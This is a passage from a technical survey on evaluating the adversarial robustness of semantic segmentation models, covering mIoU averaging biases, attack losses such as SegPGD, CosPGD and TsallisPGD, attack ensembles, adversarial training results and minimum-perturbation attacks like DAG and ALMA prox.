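One explanation is that the calculation gives a score of zero to any class the model wrongly predicts, as in the second rule above, so stray pixels lower the average. Another is that the clean and attacked scores treat missing classes differently. We can't tell which is right from the published figures. Either way, 13.20% is a poor estimate of how many small objects the attack removes. A direct test would sort the objects by size and report how many of each size remain after the attack.

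The per-image average is also biased towards classes that appear in many images, as Wang and colleagues note, and on Pascal VOC the background appears in nearly all of them. On an image that is 74% background and contains one kind of object, the program that labels everything as background scores (0.74 + 0)/2 = 37%, well above the 13% of all three attacked models. Its pooled mIoU is only 0.74/21, or 3.5%. This bias may explain much of PSPNet's apparent tie with Croce's models, since under attack PSPNet labels only 9% of object pixels correctly, compared with 55.5% for the small model.

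Wang and colleagues describe an average that avoids both problems. It first averages each class's IoU over the images that contain that class, then averages over classes. This gives the bird class the correct score of 0.45 and the all-background program a score of 3.5%.

On clean images, the choice between these averages seems to matter little for ranking models. Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks and tested them on 12 datasets, and pooled mIoU ranked the networks in nearly the same order as the class-wise average over images. An evaluator who has only worked with clean images could easily conclude that pooled mIoU is enough.

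They also recommend looking at the worst images separately, by averaging only the lowest few per cent of scores for each class. On unattacked images from Pascal Context, another dataset of everyday photographs, the 15 networks score between 46.00% and 60.17% on the class-wise average, but all score 0% on the worst 1% of images. A histogram of scores under attack should therefore be shown beside the clean histogram, because some of the zeros were there before the attack.

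### Why mIoU is hard to attack

An attacker who wants to lower pixel accuracy can work on one image at a time, because when all test images are the same size, accuracy over the test set is the mean of the per-image accuracies. Pooled mIoU can't be split up by image, because the damage from a wrong pixel depends on how many pixels of its class the model gets right in all the other images, and the attacker is changing those images too.

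Suppose a test set has two classes, road and train. One image contains 9,000 road pixels and 1,000 train pixels. The other images contain 990,000 road pixels in total and no train pixels, and the model labels all of them correctly. The attacker can make the model label the first image entirely as train or entirely as road.

| | Everything becomes train | Everything becomes road |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy on the image | 10% | 90% |
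| mIoU on the image | 5% | 45% |
| Pooled mIoU over the test set | 55% | 50% |

Labeling every pixel as train does far more damage to the image's score by either measure. But labeling every pixel as road lowers the pooled mIoU more, because the test set has no other train, so the IoU for train falls to zero, and that class counts for half of the average. The mislabeled road pixels have little effect on the pooled mIoU when 990,000 others are correct.

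Croce and colleagues get round the problem with an upper bound. Let Nₖ be the number of pixels of class k in the whole test set according to the annotators, so that Nₖ = TPₖ + FNₖ. False positives can only make the denominator of the IoU larger, so leaving them out can only raise the value:

IoUₖ = TPₖ / (TPₖ + FPₖ + FNₖ) ≤ TPₖ / (TPₖ + FNₖ) = TPₖ / Nₖ.

The right-hand side is the accuracy on class k. Averaging over the K classes gives

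mIoU ≤ (1/K) Σₖ TPₖ / Nₖ = Σₙ [ (1/K) Σₖ TPₖ,ₙ / Nₖ ].

The middle expression is the class-balanced accuracy, the same quantity as the mean class accuracy of the 2007 Pascal VOC challenge. The last step works because Nₖ depends only on the annotations, which no attack can change, so the sum splits into one term per image and the attacker can reduce each term separately. Each correct pixel of class k adds 1/(K·Nₖ) to the accuracy, whichever image it is in. In the example, a correct train pixel adds 999 times as much as a correct road pixel. Croce's group estimates Nₖ from the training images so that the attack uses no information from the test set.

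If the attacker pushes the bound to zero, mIoU must also be zero, but a high bound doesn't guarantee a high mIoU. When every pixel in the example is predicted as road, the class-balanced accuracy is 50%, almost the same as the pooled mIoU. When every pixel is predicted as train, the class-balanced accuracy is 99.5%, while the pooled mIoU is only 55%. The 9,000 false train pixels greatly reduce the IoU of the train class, but they barely lower the bound because they are a small share of all road pixels. An attacker who minimizes the bound will tend to erase rare classes, and may overlook the damage possible from making the model predict those classes where they don't belong.

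The bound is useful in practice. Croce and colleagues used an attack based on the bound to reduce the tiny model's mIoU to 38.4% and its accuracy to 77.4% on Pascal VOC at 8/255. Another of their attacks, designed to lower accuracy, reduced accuracy further, to 73.9%, but reduced mIoU only to 41.3%, so which attack is stronger depends on the metric.

### Choosing the worst mix of attacks

Different attacks work best on different images, so evaluators often run several and keep the worst result. This is easy for accuracy, because they can pick the attack that leaves the fewest correct pixels in each image. For pooled mIoU, the worst attack on one image depends on which attacks are chosen for all the others. Three attacks and 100 images give 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many to try.

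Croce and colleagues search for a bad combination greedily:

1. Find the single attack that gives the lowest pooled mIoU over the test set, and assign it to every image.
2. Go through the images in random order. For each, check whether switching to another attack would lower the pooled mIoU, and switch if it does.
3. Repeat the second step, with a new random order each time, until a whole round brings no improvement.

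The search typically takes five to ten rounds. Once the attacks have run, it takes almost no extra compute because it uses only the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives for each image and attack. For the tiny model at 8/255, the best single attack reduced mIoU to 38.4%, and mixing three attacks in this way reduced it to 34.6%.

The search stops when no single switch lowers the score. Changing two images at once might still lower it, so the search may miss the worst mix.

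Halmosi and colleagues use a simpler rule. For both the pooled and the per-image score, they choose the attack that gives the lowest mIoU on each image. This finds the worst per-image average, but it can miss the worst pooled score, as the road and train example shows. A greedy search over the same ten attacks could probably lower their pooled figures somewhat.

### What recent benchmarks report

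The per-image average has not become standard. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) evaluates 76 segmentation models on four datasets and records mIoU, mean class accuracy and pixel accuracy. It runs on MMSegmentation, a widely used library whose published scores Wang and colleagues list as pooled mIoU. The benchmark summarizes robustness as the lowest mIoU under any of three attacks on a dataset, which is a milder test than searching for the worst combination of attacks across images.

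*SemSegBench & DetecBench* justifies using mIoU alone by showing that the three metrics correlate strongly. Under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 this is weak evidence, because almost all the models fail completely, and models that score near zero on one metric will score near zero on the others. The correlation also holds on corrupted images and under attacks that limit the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any one pixel value, where models keep more of their performance. This is better evidence, but only about these three metrics. All three give a small object little weight compared with a large one of the same class, so their agreement doesn't show whether small objects are still segmented correctly.

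Accuracy and mIoU can also give different rankings of models that do resist attack. In the results of Croce and colleagues at 8/255, the tiny model has the higher accuracy (71.7% against 71.0%), but the small model has the higher mIoU (36.4% against 34.6%). Both differences are modest.

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) also uses mIoU to compare attacks on PSPNet and DeepLabV3, and *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) uses it for attacks on SAM3, a model that segments whatever a user indicates with a point, a box or a few words. With such prompts, there may be no fixed list of classes to average over, so the mean in mIoU could be taken over objects, prompts, video frames or whole videos. Each choice would give a different weight to a small object that the model misses.

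## Attacks within a fixed perturbation size

The accuracy or mIoU that a model keeps under attack depends on the quality of the attack as well as on the model. Most of the scores in the previous section come from bounded attacks, which search for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed size ε. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* describes the quantity these scores estimate, which is the worst performance an attacker could cause with a given budget. Because an attack can miss the most damaging perturbation, its score is only an upper limit on that worst performance, and a better attack may lower it.

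Since 2022 researchers have brought many such figures down, often by changing only the loss that the attack maximises.

### From a count to a loss

When pixel accuracy is the criterion, the bounded problem is to

maximise Σᵢ [ argmaxₖ f(x + δ)ₖ,ᵢ ≠ yᵢ ] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every colour value of x + δ staying in the valid range. The sum is the number of wrong pixels. PGD can't maximise it directly, because a very small change to the image usually flips no label at all. The count then stays the same and its gradient is zero. The attacker needs a substitute that changes smoothly, so PGD maximises Σᵢ L(f(x + δ)ᵢ, yᵢ), where L is a loss for a single pixel.

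An attacker who sees only the model's labels has no gradients to use, but can optimise the number of changed labels directly. *SegPAR* (2026) describes such an attack, which limits how many pixels may change rather than how much each colour value may change. It searches for the perturbation that makes the largest share of labels differ from the clean prediction. This objective is still a proxy, since the stated goal is to lower mIoU.

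### Why cross-entropy stalls

The usual substitute is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. PGD gives the same result whether this loss is summed or averaged over the pixels, because it uses only the sign of the gradient.

Suppose a model labels one pixel correctly, with p = 0.9, and another incorrectly, with p = 0.01, where p is the probability it gives the true class. Their cross-entropy losses are 0.11 and 4.61, which average 2.36. An attacker could flip the correct pixel by lowering its p to 0.4 while another class rises to 0.6, which would raise the average to 2.76. Lowering the wrong pixel's p from 0.01 to 0.001 would instead raise the average to 3.51. That increase is nearly three times as large, even though it flips no pixels.

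The gradient has the same bias. Croce and colleagues measure a pixel's influence on the attack by the gradient of its loss with respect to its K logits. For cross-entropy, the squared length of this gradient satisfies

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖∇L‖² ≤ (1 − p)² + (1 − p).

Both limits grow as p falls, so the more wrong a pixel is, the more it influences the next step. Measured by (1 − p)², the correct pixel's influence is 0.1² = 0.01 and the wrong pixel's is 0.99² = 0.98, 98 times as much. PGD sums the contributions of all pixels before taking the sign, so pixels that are already wrong can determine which way the colours move.

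This property is sensible for training, because the developer wants to correct the model's mistakes. It also does little harm in attacks on image classifiers, since a classifier gives each image one label and the attack is over once that label is wrong. An attack on a segmentation model has to continue when some pixels are wrong and others are not. Matyasko and colleagues blame early attacks that used this loss for a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

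### Moving the effort to correct pixels

Jindong Gu and colleagues addressed the problem in *SegPGD* (2022) by splitting the loss into two sums, one over the pixels that are still correct and one over those that are wrong:

The loss is L = (1 − λ) · Σ over correct pixels of (−log pᵢ) + λ · Σ over wrong pixels of (−log pᵢ), where λ = (t − 1)/2T.

Here t is the current iteration and T the total number. At the first iteration λ is zero and only correctly classified pixels contribute to the loss. If λ stayed at zero, pixels that the attack had flipped could flip back without affecting the loss, so λ rises towards one half, where both sums have the same weight and the loss is cross-entropy again. If the two example pixels kept their probabilities, the wrong one would again have more influence than the correct one after less than a fifth of the iterations.

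*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2024) replaces SegPGD's split between correct and wrong pixels with a gradual weight. SegPGD treats a barely misclassified pixel the same as a badly misclassified one. CosPGD multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If all the remaining probability belongs to one other class, the weight is 0.99 for the correct example pixel and 0.01 for the wrong one. Because the weight doesn't depend on whether a pixel is classified correctly, the method also works for optical flow, where the model outputs a motion for each pixel instead of a class.

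Agnihotri's group found that the gradient changed direction less often between iterations under CosPGD than under PGD or SegPGD. In their tests on ADE20K with SegFormer, another segmentation network, CosPGD was stronger than both across perturbation sizes and numbers of iterations. *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) proposes a related scheme that weights each pixel by the model's uncertainty and can be added to any untargeted attack that sums losses over pixels.

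Croce's group tried the most drastic weighting, ignoring wrong pixels altogether. Their masked cross-entropy is −log p where the model's label is correct and zero where it is wrong. The whole step then serves to flip correct pixels, but nothing keeps flipped pixels wrong. A pixel can repeatedly become correct again, return to the loss and be flipped back.

They also tried a loss that keeps wrong pixels but gives them little weight. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however wrong the pixel is. From the derivation that Croce and colleagues give, its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

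½ · p · log((1 + p)/p).

This factor is 0.34 for the correct example pixel and 0.023 for the wrong one. Squaring the factor and multiplying by (1 − p)² gives influences of 0.0011 and 0.0005. The correct pixel now has about twice as much influence as the wrong one, which still has enough to keep it from flipping back.

Croce and colleagues conjecture that masking works best at large perturbation sizes, where flipped pixels are far from flipping back, and that the Jensen–Shannon loss works best at small ones, where many pixels are close to the boundary between two classes. Their results on the tiny model for Pascal VOC fit this. At 4/255, the Jensen–Shannon attack leaves 88.7% of pixels correct and masked cross-entropy leaves 89.2%. At 12/255, the Jensen–Shannon attack leaves 38.6% correct and masked cross-entropy leaves 31.5%.

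### A different criterion, a different winner

All of these losses target pixel accuracy, since they weight each pixel by how the model labels it, not by how common its class is. To attack mIoU, Croce and colleagues divide the masked loss at each pixel by the number of training pixels in its correct class, based on their upper bound on mIoU.

At a perturbation size of 12/255, ordinary masked cross-entropy leaves the tiny model with 31.5% accuracy and 10.3% mIoU, while the class-balanced version leaves it with 36.9% accuracy and 6.7% mIoU. Both attacks use the same images, perturbation size and number of iterations, but each is stronger by the measure its loss was built for. Croce's group compared five single attacks in 18 combinations of model and perturbation size. Masked cross-entropy gave the lowest accuracy in 11 of them, and the class-balanced version gave the lowest mIoU in 15.

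An evaluator who attacks accuracy and then reports mIoU therefore tends to overstate robustness. In this example, they would report an mIoU of 10.3%, although another attack with the same budget lowers it to 6.7%.

### TsallisPGD and an adjustable focus

Matyasko and colleagues replace the choice between fixed weightings with a single adjustable number, q. Their attack, TsallisPGD, uses the loss

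L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q).

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes cross-entropy. At q = 0 it is 1 − p, and its average over the image is the expected share of pixels the model would get wrong if it sampled each label from its predicted probabilities. This is about as close as a smooth loss comes to the count of wrong pixels in the bounded problem.

The squared gradient of L_q equals that of cross-entropy multiplied by p^(2(1−q)). At q = −2 the exponent is 6, so the correct example pixel gets a weight of 0.9⁶ = 0.53 and an influence of 0.53 × 0.01 = 0.0053. The wrong pixel gets a weight of 0.01⁶ = 10⁻¹² and has an influence of about the same size. The correct pixel therefore has more than five billion times the influence of the wrong one, whereas under cross-entropy the wrong pixel had 98 times the influence of the correct one.

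Multiplying the weight by (1 − p)² and setting the derivative to zero shows which pixels influence the attack most. The peak is at

p = (1 − q)/(2 − q).

| q | Influence peaks at p = | Correct pixel (p = 0.9) | Wrong pixel (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.0090 | 0.0098 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0081 | 0.000098 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.0053 | about 10⁻¹² |

No value of q is best everywhere. On the tiny Pascal VOC model, q = 0.5 gave the lowest accuracy at 4/255, q = 0 at 8/255 and q = −1 at 12/255. This agrees with the conjecture of Croce's group, because q = 0.5 gives misclassified pixels some influence, as the Jensen–Shannon loss does, while q = −1 nearly ignores them, as masking does. An adversarially trained Cityscapes model did not follow the same order.

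TsallisPGD therefore changes q during the attack, from −2 at the start to 1 at the end. Matyasko and colleagues chose this range from six candidates using separate validation images, then used it for every model. The attack begins with pixels that the model labels correctly with fairly high confidence and ends with plain cross-entropy, as SegPGD does.

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* introduces EroSeg, another attack from 2026, which works in the opposite order. It starts with correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and raises that limit at each iteration, so that the damage spreads from uncertain pixels to stable ones. It also gives objects a weight of 0.7 and background a weight of 0.3. The limit reaches 0.996 by the fifth iteration, so EroSeg soon resembles masked cross-entropy with extra weight on objects. The EroSeg and TsallisPGD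 papers don't test each other's attack, and it is unclear which order works better.

Reweighting does little for pixels that the model labels with almost complete confidence, because the factor (1 − p)² remains, and it is only 10⁻⁸ at p = 0.9999. In the EroSeg experiments, an attack aimed only at correctly classified pixels with a confidence of 1 had very little effect.

### How much the loss matters

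Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses under equal conditions. Each attack had 300 iterations, one random start and the same automatic method for choosing the step size. These are their results for the tiny model on Pascal VOC, where lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Loss | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 | mIoU at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0% | 77.2% | 53.1% | 23.2% |
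| SegPGD | 88.7% | 73.0% | 35.9% | 11.6% |
| CosPGD | 88.8% | 73.1% | 34.6% | 12.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7% | 74.0% | 38.4% | 15.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2% | 73.8% | 31.5% | 10.1% |
| TsallisPGD | 88.7% | 72.8% | 30.7% | 9.7% |

At 4/255, the choice of loss hardly matters. Nearly nine in ten pixels stay correct, so the few misclassified ones have little effect on the attack. At 12/255, a researcher who used only cross-entropy would report that more than half of the pixels stay correct, although TsallisPGD leaves fewer than a third correct.

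TsallisPGD had the best average rank on both accuracy and mIoU across 21 combinations of model and perturbation size. But the comparison leaves out the class-balanced loss, which reduced mIoU to 6.7% on this model at 12/255 in tests by Croce's group. The two studies' results for masked cross-entropy are almost identical, so the figures are probably comparable. If they are, TsallisPGD is not the strongest known attack on mIoU for this model at 12/255.

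The search method also matters. Croce and colleagues found that CosPGD left 56.6% of pixels correct at 12/255, whereas Matyasko's group got 34.6% with the same loss. Croce's group had run CosPGD and SegPGD using ordinary PGD with a fixed step size, but ran their own losses using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. They also started their own attacks with a larger perturbation limit and then reduced it, using 2ε for the first 90 of 300 iterations, 1.5ε for the next 90 and ε for the last 120. Matyasko and colleagues applied both improvements to every attack, and much of the older losses' disadvantage disappeared. At 12/255 CosPGD even beat the Jensen–Shannon loss.

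### Several attacks on every image

Since different losses expose different weaknesses, Croce and colleagues combine masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version and the Jensen–Shannon loss in an ensemble called SEA. SEA runs an attack with each loss for 300 iterations and keeps the worst result, separately for accuracy and for mIoU. On the tiny model at 12/255, it leaves 28.1% accuracy and 5.5% mIoU, lower than any of the three attacks alone. Raising the number of iterations from 300 to 500 lowers the scores by only about 0.1 points, which suggests that running these attacks longer would help little, though a different attack could still do better.

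Halmosi and colleagues use a more varied set of ten attacks. Four use losses from an earlier version of SEA, and four are minimum-perturbation attacks whose results the researchers clip to 8/255. The other two are their own and replace PGD's fixed steps with Adam, a common training optimiser. One maximises plain cross-entropy, and the other, PAdam-Cos, minimises the cosine similarity between the model's logits and the correct label map. Unlike SEA's current class-balanced loss, none of the ten gives rare classes extra weight, so the set is probably stronger against accuracy than against pooled mIoU.

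Halmosi's group used the ten attacks to test a popular form of adversarial training in which half of each batch is attacked images and half is clean ones. Models trained this way had seemed robust while performing almost normally. One was DDC-AT, published by Xiaogang Xu and colleagues in 2021. Another, which Gu and colleagues trained on SegPGD attacks, reportedly kept an mIoU of 17.0% on Pascal VOC after 100 iterations of SegPGD at 8/255.

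Without an attack, the half-and-half models in the main results were 88% to 93% accurate. Under the ten attacks at 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.51% or less for all of them, across two datasets and two architectures. The models that Gu's group trained weren't public, so Halmosi and colleagues could not test them and instead trained their own with the published code. Their result still counts strongly against the method.

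DDC-AT training had some effect at much smaller perturbations. At 0.25/255 on Cityscapes, under the strongest single attack in the comparison by Matyasko's group, an ordinary PSPNet classified 6.5% of pixels correctly and the DDC-AT version classified 62.9% correctly. At 1/255, the DDC-AT version classified only 2.7% correctly.

A DeepLabv3 model trained with DDC-AT would have looked robust if tested only with a weak attack. Its per-image mIoU is 49.63% on clean Cityscapes images, and DAG with its smaller step size lowers that only to 45.29%. PAdam-Cos lowers it to 0.64%, and the ten attacks together lower it to 0.02%.

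The strongest attack also varies from model to model. Against a DeepLabv3 model trained entirely on SegPGD attacks, plain cross-entropy with Adam was the strongest single attack by per-image mIoU, which it reduced to 23.11%. The Jensen–Shannon attack reduced it to 25.14% and masked cross-entropy to 26.23%. Cross-entropy is a poor choice as the only loss, but this result is a good reason to keep it in an ensemble.

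### Models that still resist at 4/255 and 8/255

The models from Croce's group are among the few that keep a substantial part of their performance under strong attacks. The group trained all the models below on attacks of size 4/255 and tested them with SEA. Each cell gives accuracy, then mIoU.

| Model | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, tiny | 92.7% / 75.2% | 88.6% / 64.9% | 71.7% / 34.6% |
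| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, small | 93.1% / 76.6% | 89.1% / 66.0% | 71.0% / 36.4% |
| Pascal VOC, PSPNet | 90.6% / 68.9% | 81.5% / 47.7% | 50.6% / 11.2% |
| ADE20K, UPerNet, tiny | 70.5% / 31.7% | 55.5% / 17.2% | 26.4% / 4.9% |
| ADE20K, Segmenter | 69.1% / 28.7% | 55.3% / 14.9% | 33.3% / 5.3% |

At 4/255, the two UPerNet models on Pascal VOC keep more than 85% of their original mIoU. At 8/255 they keep a little under half, and their accuracy of about 71% is below the 74% that a program gets by labeling everything as background. On ADE20K the models keep roughly half of their mIoU at 4/255 and less than a fifth at 8/255, so they have little robustness at the larger size.

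Much of these models' resistance comes from how their training starts. The main part of a segmentation network, the backbone, usually comes from an image classifier, and Croce and colleagues use one that was already adversarially trained. After 50 passes through the Pascal VOC training data with two attack steps per image, the model kept 86.7% accuracy at 4/255 when it started from a robust classifier, compared with 2.6% when it started from a normal one. They used plain cross-entropy for the training attacks because their new losses brought no improvement there.

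On Cityscapes, the best results at 8/255 come from the models that Halmosi and colleagues trained entirely on SegPGD attacks. Their PSPNet keeps 69.84% accuracy and 20.29% pooled mIoU under the ten attacks. But this training lowers its mIoU on clean images to 31.19%, about half the 66.28% of an ordinary PSPNet.

All these figures could still be too high. SEA relies on gradients, and some defences make gradients useless without making the model more robust, a problem known as gradient masking. Croce and colleagues say that adversarially trained models don't usually have this problem, but they recommend adding a strong gradient-free attack, which SEA lacks. SegPAR is gradient-free, but it limits the number of changed pixels, so its results are hard to compare with those at a fixed ℓ∞ size. *FSPGD* is another option, because the attacker computes perturbations on one model by changing its internal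 features, and these perturbations also work on other models.

The most recent defence, EroSeg-AT, trains models on EroSeg attacks. Its best DeepLabv3 model on Pascal VOC has an mIoU of 71.49% without an attack and 26.59% after 20 iterations of PGD at 8/255. The same architecture trained on ordinary PGD attacks has an mIoU of 25.13% under the same attack, about 1.5 points lower.

It remains unclear whether the model is robust at all. The EroSeg paper tests it only against PGD with 10 and 20 iterations and an older attack called CW. It doesn't use SEA or anything like the ten attacks. The mIoU fell from 39.88% after 10 iterations to 26.59% after 20, so it was still dropping fast when the test stopped. Even an undefended DeepLabv3 kept 5.50% in this test, though stronger attacks reduce such models to zero. EroSeg-AT also trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images, much like the half-and-half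 models that looked robust until Halmosi and colleagues attacked them.

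## The smallest perturbation that meets the criterion

A researcher who runs a bounded attack fixes the size of the perturbation and measures the damage. It is also possible to fix the damage, say 99% of pixels wrong, and search for the smallest perturbation that causes it. For an image x, that size is

r(ν) = min ‖δ‖∞ subject to APSR(x + δ) ≥ ν,

where every colour value of x + δ has to stay in the valid range. Rony and colleagues set ν at 99%. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, leave the error level open, so that one can look at r(50%) as well as r(99%).

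### Size and damage on one curve

Write D(ε) for the greatest damage an attacker can do within a perturbation size ε:

D(ε) = max APSR(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A higher threshold never needs a smaller perturbation, so r(ν) cannot fall as ν rises. Any perturbation that fits within 1/255 also fits within 2/255, so D(ε) cannot fall as ε rises. The two functions are inverses of each other:

r(ν) ≤ ε exactly when D(ε) ≥ ν.

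Both sides mean that some perturbation no larger than ε makes at least a share ν of the pixels wrong. (A tie between two scores can put the exact minimum out of reach, but an attacker can get as close to it as they like.)

Suppose an attacker can choose only the five sizes in this table, and that the greatest damage on one image is as follows.

| Perturbation size ε | Greatest damage D(ε) |
|---|---|
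| 0 | 4% |
| 0.1/255 | 35% |
| 0.2/255 | 92% |
| 0.3/255 | 99.2% |
| 0.4/255 | 99.9% |

The table gives the result of a bounded test when read from left to right, and the smallest perturbation size, r(ν), when read from right to left: r(90%) = 0.2/255, r(99%) = 0.3/255 and r(99.9%) = 0.4/255. For any ν up to 4%, r(ν) is zero because the model's ordinary mistakes already meet the criterion.

For some models, r(ν) is infinite. A model that labels every pixel as background gets only the object pixels wrong, so on a Pascal VOC image that is 26% objects, no perturbation can make 99% of its labels wrong. Halmosi and Jelasity expect a perturbation that meets the criterion to exist for real networks, since an attacker with no size limit can replace the image with any other.

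For a whole test set, researchers usually plot the share of images with r(ν) > ε against ε. This failure curve shows what share of images withstand attacks of each size. If all images have equally many counted pixels, averaging the curve's height at ε over all thresholds ν from 0 to 100% gives the mean pixel accuracy under the worst attack of size ε. In the example, an attack of size 0.2/255 makes 92% of the pixels wrong, so accuracy is 8%. The attack fails at every threshold above 92%, which is also 8% of all thresholds. The same relationship holds for every image and every attack size. A plot for ν = 99% therefore shows only one of the curves that are averaged to give the accuracy.

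Croce and colleagues' results at fixed perturbation bounds suggest how much r(ν) depends on ν in practice. They used SEA to attack an ordinary, undefended UPerNet model on Pascal VOC. On average, 6.6% of the model's labels were wrong without an attack, 30.0% at 0.25/255, 68.9% at 0.5/255 and 95.1% at 1/255. Raising the error from 30% to 95% thus took about four times the perturbation. These averages over images don't give r(ν) for any single image.

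### Every attack gives an upper bound

If an attack finds a perturbation of size s that makes 99% of the pixels wrong, then r(99%) is at most s, and it could be much smaller. As in a bounded test, a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

Running several attacks on each image and keeping the smallest successful perturbation gives a tighter bound. Halmosi and Jelasity do this with three attacks.

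A bounded attack can also estimate r(ν) if the researcher repeats it at different sizes. Rony and colleagues did this with PGD, using a 13-step binary search that moved to a smaller size if at least 99% of pixels were wrong and to a larger one if not. This narrows the answer to within 2⁻¹³ of the full colour range, or about 0.03/255. The search assumes that an attack which works at one size also works at every larger size. That is true of the best possible attack, but a real one may succeed at 2/255 and fail at 4/255. The search can then move to sizes above 4/255 and miss the success at 2/255.

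### DAG, step by step

DAG was the main earlier method for this problem, although it does not actually minimise anything. In the original version, Xie and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random reassignment of the classes for the image, so that, for example, every road pixel gets the false label "sky" and every car pixel the false label "fence".
2. Find the pixels that the model still labels correctly.
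3. For each of these pixels, compute the gradient that raises the score of the false label and lowers the score of the correct one. Add the gradients up.
4. Rescale the sum so that its largest entry is half a step on the 8-bit scale, and add it to the image.
5. Return to the second step, and stop when no pixel is correct or after 200 iterations.

Each iteration adds (0.5/‖g‖∞) · g to colour values between 0 and 255, where g is the summed gradient. The attack needed an average of 32 iterations on one early segmentation network and 54 on another, and fewer than 1% of images reached the limit.

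According to a footnote in the DAG paper, Xie and colleagues left pixels whose correct label is background unchanged to keep the implementation simple. This suggests a different explanation for the mIoU of 4.09% that remained after their attack on Pascal VOC. If the background kept an IoU of 86% and the other 20 classes fell to zero, the mean over 21 classes would be 86/21, or 4.1%. The attack may therefore have caused nearly every object pixel to be misclassified, and the remaining mIoU may come almost entirely from background pixels, which it never targeted.

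The version that Rony and colleagues tested stops at 99%. It also lowers the correct class's score relative to its strongest rival instead of a randomly chosen label, and it can run for up to 500 iterations. They used step sizes of 0.003 and 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.77/255 and 0.26/255).

DAG never removes a change that later steps have made unnecessary. The step size also limits how small the result can be. With the smaller of the two steps, the perturbation has a norm of about 0.26/255 after one iteration. That is already more than ALMA prox, the attack Rony's group developed, typically needs in total on one of the Cityscapes models below.

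### ALMA prox, step by step

To express the constraint that pixel i must be wrong, Rony and colleagues compute

cᵢ = (score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Suppose a pixel's scores are 5 for road, 3 for car and 1 for sky, and road is correct. Then c = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the attack swaps the scores of road and car, c becomes −0.5. The constraint requires c to be negative. Doubling all the scores leaves c unchanged, so a model does not look harder to fool just because its scores are larger.

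With two million such constraints, the attack cannot enforce each one exactly. It converts them into penalties and minimises

‖δ‖∞ + Σᵢ P(w · cᵢ),

where P is positive for a pixel that is still correct and negative for one that is wrong. Every pixel has its own adjustable weight inside P. If a pixel stays correct, its weight grows and the attack works harder on it; once the pixel is wrong, the weight can fall again. At the initial settings, a pixel with c = 0.5 contributes about 0.50 to the sum and one with c = −0.5 contributes −0.33. However wrong a pixel becomes, its contribution never goes below −1, so the attack gains little by pushing it further.

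The attack may never succeed on some pixels, and their weights would keep growing, so ALMA prox gradually drops the hardest 1% of pixels from the sum. In a test on one Cityscapes model, dropping them gave slightly smaller perturbations than keeping every pixel.

The factor w balances the penalties against the norm. If fewer than 99% of pixels are wrong, the attack raises w by about 2% to push harder on changing the labels. If the attack meets the criterion, it lowers w by about 2% so the norm can shrink further. The value of w always stays between 0.1 and 1.

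That leaves the norm itself, which is awkward to reduce by gradient descent. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient usually affects a single colour value out of the 6.3 million in a Cityscapes image. Reducing that one value helps only until the next largest takes over. ALMA prox therefore alternates between an ordinary gradient step on the penalties and a proximal step, which finds the list of changes p that minimises

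½ Σⱼ (pⱼ − δⱼ)² + λ · maxⱼ |pⱼ|.

The first term keeps p close to the current perturbation δ, and the second rewards a smaller maximum. The solution is to choose a limit β and cut every larger change down to it. For three changes of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and λ = 0.3, the best limit is 0.3, and the result is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The two cuts, 0.2 and 0.1, add up to λ. In general, the step removes a total of λ from the largest changes and leaves the small ones alone. (The full method also weights each colour value by the size of its recent gradients, which speeds up the search.)

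Rony and colleagues find β by repeatedly narrowing an interval, which takes at most 29 rounds and also keeps every colour value in the valid range. The 500 gradient computations take most of the time. On a full-size Cityscapes image, ALMA prox took 162 seconds for a DeepLabV3+ network, while DAG, which can stop early, took 20 seconds with the larger step.

### How little it takes

Rony and colleagues ran these attacks on the Pascal VOC and Cityscapes validation sets. They compared the attacks with PGD, using the interval search described above, and with FMN and PDPGD, two minimum-perturbation attacks they adapted from image classification. The table gives the results for DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone on Cityscapes at ν = 99%, in units of 1/255. In the targeted attacks, 99% of pixels had to match the same plausible street scene for every image.

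| Attack | Untargeted: median | Untargeted: average | Targeted: median | Targeted: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA prox | 0.24 | 0.26 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| PDPGD | 1.06 | 2.82 | 14.51 | 14.41 |
| FMN | 1.97 | 96.57 | 255 | 254.36 |
| DAG, smaller step | 5.95 | 9.39 | 10.96 | 40.28 |
| DAG, larger step | 6.30 | 7.51 | 11.34 | 12.96 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 255 | 236.77 | 3.49 | 3.71 |

On the median image, ALMA prox needs about a twenty-fifth of the perturbation DAG needs. A researcher with only DAG would have estimated r(99%) at around 6/255, where people may start to notice the change. The true value is no more than 0.24/255 for half of the images, and ALMA prox found a perturbation below 0.55/255 for every image.

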